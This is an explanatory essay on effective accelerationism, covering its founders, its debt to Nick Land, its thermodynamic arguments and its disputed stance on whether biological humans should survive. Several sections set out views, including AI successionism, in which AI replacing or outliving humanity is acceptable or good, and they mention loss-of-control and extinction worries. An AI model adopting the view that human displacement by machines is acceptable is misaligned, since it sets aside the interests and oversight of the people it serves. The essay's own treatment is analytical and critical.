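# Effective accelerationism and the survival of biological humans

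## The movement, its founders and its vocabulary

Effective accelerationism is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Supporters shorten the name to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack". They want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. Most of them oppose regulation of AI and expect free markets to handle its risks better than governments would. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) summarizes their view as the belief that driving technology forward, almost regardless of the consequences, is the only ethically justifiable course.

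The founders also do not think that biological humans have to be the ones who carry civilisation forward. Arguments about this tend to conflate three claims: the prediction that AI will not destroy humanity, the value judgement that it would not matter in itself if AI replaced humanity, and the stronger view, held by some, that AI ought to replace humanity. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two. For example, someone who is sure that AI will leave humans unharmed may still think that their replacement would be a catastrophe.

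### How e/acc began

Early in the Covid pandemic, a handful of pseudonymous users started meeting late at night on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice-chat feature. According to Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), many of them worked at big technology companies and found the work unambitious, and the pseudonyms let them complain without trouble from their employers. One of them called himself "Beff Jezos", after the founder of Amazon. In a March 2023 conversation, in diyhpl.us' transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that he had worked in physics, had "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and met another regular, bayeslord, in these rooms. They talked about the meaning of life and "bonded over" making fun of effective altruists and people who worked on AI safety.

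In May 2022 four of these accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter, the earliest known statement of e/acc. Jezos announced the movement in a tweet the same month, and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which listed the ideas from physics and economics that they took to underlie the movement.

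The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) parodies effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists came to see human extinction caused by AI as one of the world's gravest problems, and they urged AI companies to be cautious. E/acc's founders call people who expect disaster from AI "doomers", and people who want to slow technology down "decels", short for decelerationists. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic of both movements, thinks they are closely related despite this hostility. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres describes their visions of the future as "more or less identical" and places both far from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as algorithmic bias.

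### Who Beff Jezos is

Few people knew who ran the Jezos account until 1 December 2023, when Forbes named Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former quantum computing engineer at Google. The magazine cited a voice comparison by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver and said the disclosure was in the public interest. Verdon had not agreed to be named. He posted a photograph of himself under his real name the next day and discussed e/acc on Lex Fridman's podcast later that month.

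Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University and quantum computing at the University of Waterloo, and he helped write TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for machine learning on quantum computers. According to the account he gave as Jezos, retold by Asparouhova, he left his big-company job after three years, disgusted with the life. He sold his car, moved back in with his parents and took out a personal loan to start a company, buying $100,000 worth of AI processors. He said in 2023 that he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes" because he saw talented colleagues learning to think of their own work as harmful. Extropic, the company he co-founded in 2022, designs computer hardware for AI.

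### Who took up the label

The best-known adopters are the investors Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator, which funds and trains new technology companies. Both added "e/acc" to their profiles on X, as did some other founders and investors. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as formalizing a position that e/acc's followers already held. Within months Andreessen was the movement's public face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) presented him as the champion of e/acc, in opposition to the industry leaders who had signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

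Below that level, the movement has little structure. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, told Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that when he went looking for allies he found no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network of people. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, did organise a gathering of about 65 people, and in November 2023 Extropic co-sponsored a club night in San Francisco where hundreds danced under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". The musician Grimes played there, though she said she deeply disagreed with the movement's ideas. An e/acc wiki describes Jezos, with reasonable accuracy, as "the primary leader of the leaderless movement".

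People join by adding "e/acc" to their profiles, and they can mean quite different things by it. Nick Davidov, an investor in AI companies, treats e/acc as a practical attitude, based on the idea that growth produces the resources to repair whatever damage it does. Pandey told Dodds that building AI is in line with "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Asparouhova reports that an informal Twitter poll of supporters split about evenly between the political left and right. These differences limit what one can infer from the label. Verdon's views about biological humans are on record, but Davidov's version of e/acc doesn't commit him to sharing them.

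Nobody keeps a roll of members, so the movement's size in 2026 is hard to judge, but its vocabulary has spread. After Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. Disappointment followed, and a 404 Media headline called Trump, whom the industry had backed, a "decel", one of the movement's insults. Verdon still speaks for e/acc. In 2026 he gave a long interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which was recorded for the documentary *Machine God*. The interview has chapters on the movement's physics and on proposals to pause AI.

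### Nick Land's accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" is older than the movement. The critic Benjamin Noys coined it in its present sense, and in e-flux (2025) he looked back on the "brief age of manifestos" that followed and has since ended. The thinker most closely associated with the word is Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s was a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru) at the University of Warwick. Ecstatic Integration, a newsletter critical of Land, calls the Ccru's output "weird, quasi-occult critical theory" and a nihilist version of the technological optimism then current in California. Land later moved to China and took up neoreaction, an anti-democratic politics associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin.

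Land treated capitalism as an autonomous process that reorganises society around its own growth, rather than as something humans do with machines as their tools. Profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profit, and the loop speeds up. This joint process of markets and machines is usually called technocapital. In Land's account, human plans matter less and less to it, partly because deliberation takes time and the acceleration leaves less time for it. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that if a public conversation about acceleration is starting, "it's just in time to be too late". Institutions can no longer decide fast enough, so "events increasingly just happen", a situation he compares to a brake failure.

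Land concluded that the process leaves humans behind. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes Yuxi Lin's summary, in which the industrial world has its own goal of ever more upgraded versions of its technologies, "with humans becoming extinct or irrelevant". Land wanted technocapital to accelerate past the human, and Philosophy for Life interprets him as hating the human condition and wishing to see consciousness annihilated. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, distinguishes him from his admirers. The heading of Lê's Aeon essay, which QOSHE reposted as *The no-human future* (2026), contrasts Land, who "glimpsed something much darker", with terrorists and "tech bros" who treat accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon.

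E/acc kept much of this. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and it names the movement's destination as a "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which the accelerating process tends. Verdon and bayeslord share Land's belief that nobody can steer the process from above. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

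The founders differ from Land mostly in what they value and what they ask people to do. Land's process does not need consciousness, whereas the *Notes* speaks of carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. Land describes people overtaken by events, while e/acc's founders tell engineers that their work matters and that they should get on with it. The founders also replaced Land's critical theory with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Some of the movement's cheerfulness comes from the extropians, Californian enthusiasts of an earlier generation. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* recognises in e/acc the old subjects of the extropian mailing lists, which discussed nanotechnology, space settlement and the copying of minds into computers. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, has the same root as "extropian".

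### Energy, machines and the human form

Verdon describes the aim of e/acc as climbing "the Kardashev gradient". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. In the version now current, a Type I civilisation uses roughly all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation the output of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps between the types with a formula,

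K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power used, in watts. Type I then corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, and each further whole step takes ten billion times more. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a K of about 0.73; it would need some 500 times as much to reach Type I. The formula has no term for who uses the power. A civilisation of machines and a civilisation of people get the same score if they draw the same number of watts.

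E/acc's supporters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to make the climb possible. AGI is an AI that can match or surpass humans at any task or, in looser usage, at nearly any intellectual task. Superintelligence, the next stage, is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither term specifies what such a system would try to do. Alignment means making an AI's aims match those its makers or users intend. NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* describes the worry that AI might get out of control. The e/acc founders say they have nothing against alignment research. Bayeslord, tired of hearing that they oppose it, called it valuable "reliability engineering", but added that he wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose. Because alignment in this sense depends on people's intentions, a perfectly aligned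 AI could still replace biological humans if its makers did not mind whether humans continued.

Two more terms, transhumanism and posthumanism, help explain how e/acc's founders differ from most earlier technological optimists. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to exceed their present biological limits, for instance by living much longer or adding to their memory. Posthumanism has several meanings in philosophy and literary theory, but the founders use it to mean the view that the future of intelligence need not be tied to the human form. Jezos considers himself a posthumanist in this sense.

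Both views can use substrate independence, the thesis that a mind could run on materials other than living tissue (the "biological substrate" of e/acc's texts). If someone's mind could be copied into a computer and run there, a transhumanist might welcome the copy as a way for that person to live on with greater powers. A posthumanist can welcome it too, but would be equally content with a machine intelligence that wasn't copied from a person.

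## What effective accelerationists say about biological humans

On Manifold in July 2026, Verdon recalled that e/acc's first newsletter was "some notes" the group wrote down after a long Twitter Space. He and bayeslord then wrote what he calls "a proper manifesto", *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, during his last two weeks of holiday before he founded Extropic. The *Notes* is their main statement on biological humans. They introduce it as "quickly put together point-form notes", so it would be a mistake to read too much into any single word.

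### The wording of the *Notes*

The best-known line is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Taken literally, this is a modest claim, because having no particular allegiance to something doesn't mean wanting it to fail. The founders deny that living tissue has a special claim on their loyalty, but they leave open what anyone owes to the people made of it.

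The founders go further in the next line, writing that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" are posthumanists because spreading "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to other stars will mean moving it from living tissue into other materials. Their verb for this is "transduce", which means to carry a signal from one medium to another. A microphone transduces a singer's voice into an electric current while the singer goes on singing. Similarly, the plan is compatible with biological humans living on while other minds leave for the stars, but it doesn't require them to. The founders write about sending consciousness or intelligence in general, and they do not promise that anyone's memories, or anything else recognisably human, will go along.

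The founders also say that building the technology for this transfer is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. They want more intelligence in the universe and think that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" would hold it back, which gives them a reason to hurry that someone merely indifferent to what minds run on would lack.

Their argument from evolution is harder to interpret. They write that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself". But either branch can survive a fork. Chimpanzees have lasted millions of years since their line split from the human one, while Neanderthals died out. The comparison supports letting new kinds of minds appear, but it doesn't establish whether the older branch should last or how much effort should go into protecting it. The founders' warning that holding humanity in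 its current state would be a recipe for catastrophic failure also leaves these questions open, because many people who want humanity to survive don't want it to stay the same.

The founders never write in the *Notes* that humans should die out or that they should survive. Another early post, "What the F* is e/acc?", is more favorable to humans. Fridman read part of it aloud to Verdon in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded in December 2023. The post lists four goals: to harness more energy, to increase "human flourishing" through growth in population and the economy, to create AGI, and to develop space travel "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth". Two of the four name humans as the beneficiaries. The list can be reconciled with the *Notes* by counting machine descendants as part of "humanity", but a reader who saw only the list would think e/acc was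 a plan to help people.

### Five positions in the same texts

Readers have found at least five positions in these writings. Four of them are value judgements.

Human primacy is the view that biological humans should continue and should keep control of their own future, and that nothing could make up for their loss. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, stated the position of e/acc's opponents this way: "If humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that." The *Notes* offers no support for this view, and its declared destination, the technocapital singularity, is hard to reconcile with human control. The journalist whose article Low (2023) reposted describes the singularity in Land's work as the point where technology outstrips "our ability to contain it".

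On the coexistence view, new kinds of minds should arise while biological humans continue to live alongside them. The *Notes* is consistent with this view, and the four goals give it some support. Verdon's later interviews are better evidence.

Indifference is the view that it doesn't matter in itself whether future intelligence belongs to biological humans. The phrase "no particular allegiance" comes close to defining it. But the founders are indifferent only about who has the intelligence, and they care a great deal about how much of it there is. Together, these attitudes can favor machines over humans. Suppose a fixed supply of energy could sustain either one human or ten machine minds, each as intelligent as the human. Someone who wants as much intelligence as possible, and doesn't care what it runs on, has to pick the machines.

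AI successionism makes that choice a general principle. It holds that AI ought to inherit the world from humanity, even if humans die out. The founders never state this principle, but a critic can derive it from what they do state by adding the factual premise that biological humans will end up using resources less well than machines. A critic can also start from the founders' aim of following the "will of the universe", which in their physics favours higher forms of intelligence. Both arguments need a step that the *Notes* doesn't state.

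The remaining position is a forecast that AI poses no serious danger to humanity, which is compatible with all four value judgements. The *Notes* includes little about this forecast, apart from dismissing "AGI alarmists" and the worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences might take over. The forecast was more prominent in live argument. The host of Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), a recording from September 2023, thinks doom is very likely. He describes e/acc's supporters as believing that superintelligence is "unlikely to disempower humanity". He says they reason that accelerating a new technology always has the highest expected value for humanity, and that AI would have to be an exception to the rule. This is an opponent's summary, but it fits what Verdon told Fridman three months later.

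### Three cases that separate them

These positions imply similar answers to many practical questions, such as whether to build better chips, but they differ on what should happen to people.

In gradual uploading, a willing person has her neurons replaced one at a time by artificial parts that do the same job, and she stays awake throughout. At the end, no living tissue remains in her head, but no one obviously died at any point. If everybody chose this, biological humanity would end without anyone being killed. In another case, humans and AIs live side by side indefinitely. In the last case, AIs flourish for millions of years after humans have died out.

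| Position | Willing people upload gradually | Humans and AIs live side by side | AIs flourish after humans die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human primacy | Tolerable for a few, a loss if everyone does it | Acceptable while humans stay in control | A catastrophe |
| Coexistence | Welcome, if others can stay biological | The goal | A grave loss |
| Indifference | Welcome | Fine, but no better in itself than the alternatives | No loss in itself, though killing people could still be wrong |
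| AI successionism | Welcome | Acceptable for a time | Acceptable, and perhaps the right outcome |
| No danger from AI | No verdict | Expected | Not expected; no verdict on its value |

Asked on Manifold whether he would upload himself, Verdon said "absolutely". As a materialist, he thinks that an accurate enough simulation of a brain captures the person. He considers the necessary level of detail unsettled, and a simulation that had to follow every chemical reaction would take an enormous amount of computation. He advises a company that scans brain tissue, so far from flies. He isn't counting on success, and he doesn't feel a need to live forever. His willingness to upload is weak evidence of how he views other people's survival, because someone who believed firmly in human primacy might also upload if it worked.

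Some of Verdon's defenders have pointed out that if an asteroid killed everyone, or people stopped having enough children, it would be good for AI to carry on, since some conscious life is better than none. Many believers in human primacy could agree, so this case alone doesn't separate the positions. They differ on how much of the machines' flourishing they would give up to have kept humans alive. A believer in human primacy or coexistence would give up a lot, while someone indifferent to the species' survival would give up nothing for its sake, though he might still object to the deaths. Verdon doesn't directly say what he would give up in either of his long interviews.

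### What Verdon has said since

In December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he worried that AI would replace humans if it could carry consciousness forward. Verdon replied that he had learned in his own career that handing "a bit of agency" to machines gave scientists far more power to understand the world. He said humans might "dilute" themselves, with AIs doing much of the work. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI "not anchored to anything biological". This was a forecast, and he didn't say that he would regret a future in which only the machines remained.

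Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could drive humans extinct. Verdon replied that customers do the selecting by running the AIs that are useful to them, much as people bred wolves into dogs. He added that humans with AI make a powerful combination and that it was "not clear" to him that pure AI would displace it, which is a much weaker claim than "both will coexist".

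Verdon's other remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast are warmer towards people. He spoke of a responsibility to the additional humans a larger civilisation could support, and said that e/acc and effective altruism both want to "ensure humanity flourishes". He wanted people to become "formidable as humans" so that neither AI nor aliens could disrupt them. But he also said he was "for death". He argued that companies, empires and people all have to die at some point, because a system that never sheds its old parts stops adapting. He didn't consider himself an optimum that needed to stick around, and he expected better versions, "genetic forks, or other". He accepts death because it makes room for the young. If humans died out there would be no human young, so this argument extends to humanity as a whole only if one already counts machines as its young.

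In 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. They argued about morality and the "is"/"ought" gap, or whether facts about what the universe favours can show what people should want. *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* describes Leahy's method as getting Verdon to state his ultimate goal and then pushing that goal to its maximum. Some philosophies stay consistent when pushed this way and "actually want all humans to die". Land's was given as an example, and Leahy suspected that Verdon's might, on reflection, be another.

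Some who followed the debate found this unfair. Others answered that the test addresses Leahy's central worry, because he expects an unaligned superintelligence to take whatever goal it has to the extreme. It is still a poor way to find out what a person wants, because most people hold several values that limit one another, and hardly anyone's values look good when one is taken to the extreme alone. Verdon is more vulnerable to the test than most people because he ranks one value above the rest.

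He did so plainly in 2026. Speaking to Manifold, he called the intelligence of a civilisation "the ultimate good" and said how to calculate it:

intelligence of a civilisation = power used (watts) × intelligence per watt.

Like the Kardashev scale, this measure gives humans no special place, but by Verdon's own figures they currently score well on it. He said a brain runs on about 20 watts, while Mythos, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, needs perhaps a megawatt, which is enough to run 50,000 brains. The comparison is rough because he was guessing at the model's power use and one cluster can serve many users at once. He also expects the gap to narrow or close within about a decade, and Extropic says it aims to get 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. An improvement of that size would cut the brain's advantage from 50,000-fold to fivefold, weakening any argument that biological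 humans matter because they are efficient.

Hsu put the case for human primacy to Verdon three times in that conversation. He first described people who are "wedded to this ape body" and don't care if something much better comes along. Verdon said he understood, since evolution selects for creatures that want their genes to last, but that people have to look beyond that desire. He called living matter extremely rare and precious and asked for a "substrate-agnostic" morality, in which people would align themselves with the persistence of machines, and machines with the persistence of people. When Hsu asked how people should value a mind on silicon against a biological one, Verdon replied that other apes don't always share your interests either. He said that trade aligns humans with one another, and he hoped for a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs were parasites on the other.

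He then listed the paths he foresees. Humans who stay biological and unchanged will slowly lose fitness and "die out". Others will alter their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines through wearables and implants. Still other beings will be "pure synthetics", machines with no tie to humans. He expects all of this to happen whatever anyone does: "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening." In his view, people can only avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". Moments earlier he had said that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, so it is unclear where in his framework that concern comes from.

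Hsu pressed the point again, saying that opponents would want a veto if the "ape-like thing" were to disappear. Verdon replied, "accelerate or die". He said genes would drift even if people shut down every machine, and asked what it would then mean to preserve what exists now. This is a weak answer to someone who wants humanity to survive. The people Hsu was speaking for object to humanity leaving no descendants, and a population that changes slowly over thousands of generations still has them.

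Verdon said on Manifold that his views had "evolved", but he was talking about central control, which he once rejected completely and now accepts in small amounts. His views on humans have changed mainly in emphasis. The *Notes* treated the human form as something to stop clinging to. By 2026 he was calling the biological substrate "totally underexplored" and praising companies that screen embryos. He also suggested engineering people to live on Mars, and told anyone who believes in biology to "accelerate it". "It doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind," he said of e/acc's goals. These remarks allow for biological humans who are willing to change a great deal, but they don't give biology any special standing. The comparison with geocentrism, which he and bayeslord used in 2022 to argue against putting humans at the centre, came up again in both interviews.

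### The dispute over reading him

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, wondered in 2023 what he and Verdon could usefully debate. He thought they agreed about which actions lead to which outcomes, and disagreed only because he considered the outcome terrible and Verdon considered it good.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and later covered the Leahy debate in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, agreed. He said that Verdon advocates actions that Verdon expects to kill everyone, and that Verdon would say so if asked. But from surveys, Mowshowitz estimated that only perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their profiles hold this view. He thought most of the others wanted humans to survive and hadn't thought the matter through.

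Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) extends the charge to the movement. It opens by asking whether machines should exterminate and replace humanity, and sorts people into a bold few who say yes, many who say no, some who deny that there is such a choice, and others who avoid the question. It concludes that, for anyone who takes AGI seriously, e/acc's aim is to speed up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines".

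That conclusion assumes that AGI will replace humanity, which e/acc's supporters mostly reject. Even if the critics are right that replacement will follow, supporters who don't expect it aren't aiming at it. Yudkowsky's version has a similar problem, because he and Verdon disagree about outcomes, at least in public. In the Fridman interview, recorded within weeks of these exchanges, Verdon refused to give any probability that AI would kill most humans and said that a future of augmented humans was the most likely. This doesn't fit the claim that he expects his programme to kill everyone. The critics' claim about values is better supported, since Verdon is at peace with a purely synthetic future and so does disagree with Yudkowsky about how bad it would be.

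Verdon's defenders deny that he would be content with a universe of unconscious machines, because the *Notes* speaks of spreading the light of consciousness. They add that a world with less consciousness would be worse by his own standard. They also say he thinks markets will keep AI aligned, which makes e/acc a philosophy of alignment by default. Some also see confusion over terms, since Verdon would call someone who would happily live on as an upload a posthumanist, while many people would call the same person a transhumanist and find nothing sinister in it.

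Much of this is fair, and it refutes the cruder accusation that he wants everyone dead. It doesn't answer the narrower complaint, because someone can care about consciousness without caring whether any of it is human. If machines turned out to be conscious in large numbers, the end of humanity would be no loss, or even a gain, by a standard that counts only the total amount of consciousness.

Verdon told Fridman that when he wrote as Jezos he made his own thoughts "a bit more extreme", and that the movement had used "meta-irony", which leaves an audience unsure whether a speaker is serious. On Manifold he said he had deliberately taken the position opposite to the prevailing mood to create a new camp. These remarks are a reason to discount the tweets, but a much weaker reason to discount the indifference, which appears in an earnest manifesto and again, under his own name, in a relaxed conversation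 four years later.

Verdon also leaves his followers room to disagree. He described e/acc to Fridman as a "very thin cultural framework" that others are free to fork, as programmers copy a project and develop it in their own way. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, has done so with "d/acc". In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, on the a16z crypto show, he and Verdon debated whether anyone can steer acceleration, with d/acc representing a more careful pace that avoids loss of control. Someone who believes in human primacy could easily accept that version.

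### "It will not happen" and "it would not matter"

Critics often accuse e/acc supporters of switching between two replies to the warning that AI may wipe out humanity. In this account, supporters first say that it won't, and when told that this is far from certain, they say that the human form was never so important.

The two beliefs are consistent, but in his interviews Verdon wrongly uses one to avoid defending the other. When Fridman asked whether replacement scared him, Verdon said what he expected to happen, although the question was about what he valued. When Hsu said that nothing could compensate some people for the loss of humanity, Verdon explained why evolution had given them that feeling. That explanation may be correct, but evolution also gave people their love for their children, and people don't generally value that love less because of it.

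In another reply, he told Hsu, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress." If that were true, neither the forecast nor the value judgement would affect what happens. But he can't rely on this argument much, because he also says that the world is "way more steerable than you think" and that a small movement of optimists has already changed AI policy. If so, people who want to make sure that humans survive can also influence what happens.

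Verdon gives no probability of doom because he considers the world too chaotic: "I don't think that we can predict the future with that much granularity." In the same interview, he said the laws of physics make a "better and grander" future likely. These claims could both be true if broad trends are predictable even when details are not, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. But the trend he could then predict is growth, and whether biological humans share in it is one of the details. By his own reasoning, he can't assure anyone that they will.

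## The argument from thermodynamics

The founders' indifference to biology starts from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with matter that extracts energy from its surroundings, moves on through life, intelligence and capitalism, and arrives at civilisations spreading outwards in search of more energy. The founders treat all of these as one process. Their argument comes out roughly as follows:

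1. Physics makes it more likely that matter will arrange itself so as to capture free energy and dissipate it, which means turning it into waste heat.
2. Living things, and intelligent ones above all, are arrangements of this kind.
3. The more intelligent a system is, the better it finds and uses free energy.
4. Physics therefore favours futures with more intelligence, whatever that intelligence runs on.
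5. People should help along what physics favours.
6. People should therefore help intelligence to grow, whatever it runs on.

The argument's moral conclusion depends on the fifth step. The *Notes* present this step as e/acc's purpose, which is to follow the "will of the universe". The founders explain this as leaning into a "thermodynamic bias" towards greater and smarter civilisations. They put "will of the universe" in quotation marks themselves, so they presumably don't think the universe wants anything. Without this step, the argument would be a forecast, and someone who dreaded a machine future could accept all of it.

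### Entropy, free energy and the Crooks theorem

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from the outside. The air in a room has vastly more arrangements with its molecules spread out than with all of them in one corner, so the air stays spread out. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of a system and its surroundings, on average, rises or stays the same.

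Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight or assembling a protein. At a fixed temperature and volume,

F = E − TS,

where F is the free energy, E the total energy, T the absolute temperature and S the entropy. A charged battery holds plenty of free energy. Once it has run a torch until it is flat, the energy still exists as heat in the room, but nobody can run another torch on it.

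The founders trace their physics to results by Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks published his theorem in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. Written in terms of work, as in *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007), it is

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[β(W − ΔF)].

An experimenter might pull a folded molecule open, then run the same steps backwards to let it refold. Because the molecule is so small, random knocks from the surrounding water make the work required, W, vary from pull to pull. P_F(W) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the forward process, the pull, takes that much work, and P_R(−W) is the probability density that the reverse process gives the same amount back. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and the folded molecule at equilibrium, which equals the work that a perfectly reversible pull would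 need, as *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) explains. β is 1/(k_B T), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so multiplying an energy by β expresses it as a multiple of the typical thermal energy, k_B T. The exponential function is written exp.

W − ΔF is therefore the wasted work. If a pull wastes 5 k_B T, the ratio is e⁵, so a pull that takes work W is about 148 times as likely as a refolding that returns W. At 10 k_B T the ratio is about 22,000. Draining a battery wastes many orders of magnitude more work, so nobody sees a flat battery recharge itself from the warmth of the room.

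The theorem agrees well with laboratory measurements. *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem* reports measurements of the work done in unfolding and refolding a small RNA hairpin with optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects in laser light. The results matched the prediction both near equilibrium and far from it. They also gave ΔF as the amount of work at which the forward and reverse curves crossed, since the two probabilities are equal there and the exponent must be zero.

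Crooks's theorem compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal. A vase is far more likely to shatter than its fragments are to reassemble, but we can't predict from this whether the vase will fall. The founders claim much more, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. That claim requires comparing different futures, which can't be done with the theorem alone.

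### England's minimum price for a copy

Jeremy England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this reasoning to living things. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, began with the observation that one bacterium readily becomes two, while two never turn back into one bacterium and some food. Call the situation with one bacterium I and the situation with two II. England derived the inequality

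β⟨Q⟩ + ΔS_int ≥ ln[π(I→II) / π(II→I)].

Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released into the surroundings, ΔS_int is the change in the system's own entropy in units of k_B, and each π is the probability of making that transition in a given time. The left side is the total entropy produced. The more likely the forward transition is relative to the reverse, the more entropy the process must produce.

For something that copies itself at a rate g, and whose copies fall back into their original ingredients at a rate δ, this becomes

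βq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ),

with q and Δs_int now standing for the heat and the entropy change of making one copy.

England applied the formula to an RNA molecule that other researchers had bred in the laboratory to replicate quickly. It doubled in about an hour. RNA in water has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours, and England assumed that the molecule's internal entropy change was negligible. The minimum heat is then RT × ln(35,000), where RT is the thermal energy per mole, about 0.62 kilocalories at body temperature. England gives the answer as 7 kilocalories per mole, though the result is closer to 6.5. The reaction releases about 10, so the molecule replicated fairly close to the limit. DNA has a half-life of some 30 million years, and the same calculation gives 16 kilocalories. The reaction can't supply that much, so a DNA molecule couldn't copy itself this quickly through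 this reaction.

These figures are the minimum amounts of heat that replication must release. They don't imply that matter tends to release as much heat as possible. If two replicators copy themselves equally fast, England's inequality doesn't imply that the one that wastes more energy has an advantage.

England did write something that sounds closer to e/acc. His inequality can be rearranged to give an upper limit on growth that rises with the heat released, so a replicator that dissipates more "has the potential" to grow faster if its durability and internal entropy change stay the same. By England's estimate, the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat when it divides. The estimate is rough, since a 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* put the figure at less than three times. England added that the inequality alone might let the bacterium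 grow "dramatically faster" for the same heat. The speed of particular chemical reactions is more likely to limit its growth.

In England's formula, a replicator can also lower the minimum heat it must release by being less durable or less organised. England suggested that among similar competitors, one way to win is to be simpler and fall apart faster. RNA's fragility might have been an advantage over DNA for this reason. The founders of effective accelerationism would be unlikely to choose these qualities, and if physics favours them, the result isn't obviously a galactic civilisation.

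Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, later derived England's general inequality by a different route, along with a similar one that also covers quantum systems. He judged the physical ideas serious but said the biological discussion "does of course deserve further scrutiny".

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, concluded that even England's minimum for the heat released in copying RNA is unreliable. In England's derivation, δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the ingredients it came from. But the four-year half-life he used measures a different reaction, in which water breaks the RNA down into waste. England assumed that true reversal would be slower still, which would make his figure a safe minimum. Kolchinsky replies that the speed of reversal depends on how much pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying,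 is in the water. With enough of it, experimenters have seen reversal take about a minute per nucleotide, a single link of the RNA chain.

Kolchinsky also found a deeper problem. For a population of n replicators, England's formula becomes

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n,

where σ is the entropy produced in making one copy. The right side grows without limit as the population grows, while the cost of one copy stays finite. So no real replicator can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per head. Using the bacterium's ordinary death rate for δ avoids the contradiction, but then the minimum comes to 7.6 k_B T, about a forty-billionth of what England estimated that a dividing cell actually dissipates. A limit that far from the real figure hardly constrains anything. Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality and objects only to this use of it. If he is right, dissipation and replication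 are less closely connected than England thought, which weakens e/acc's first premise further.

### Dissipative adaptation

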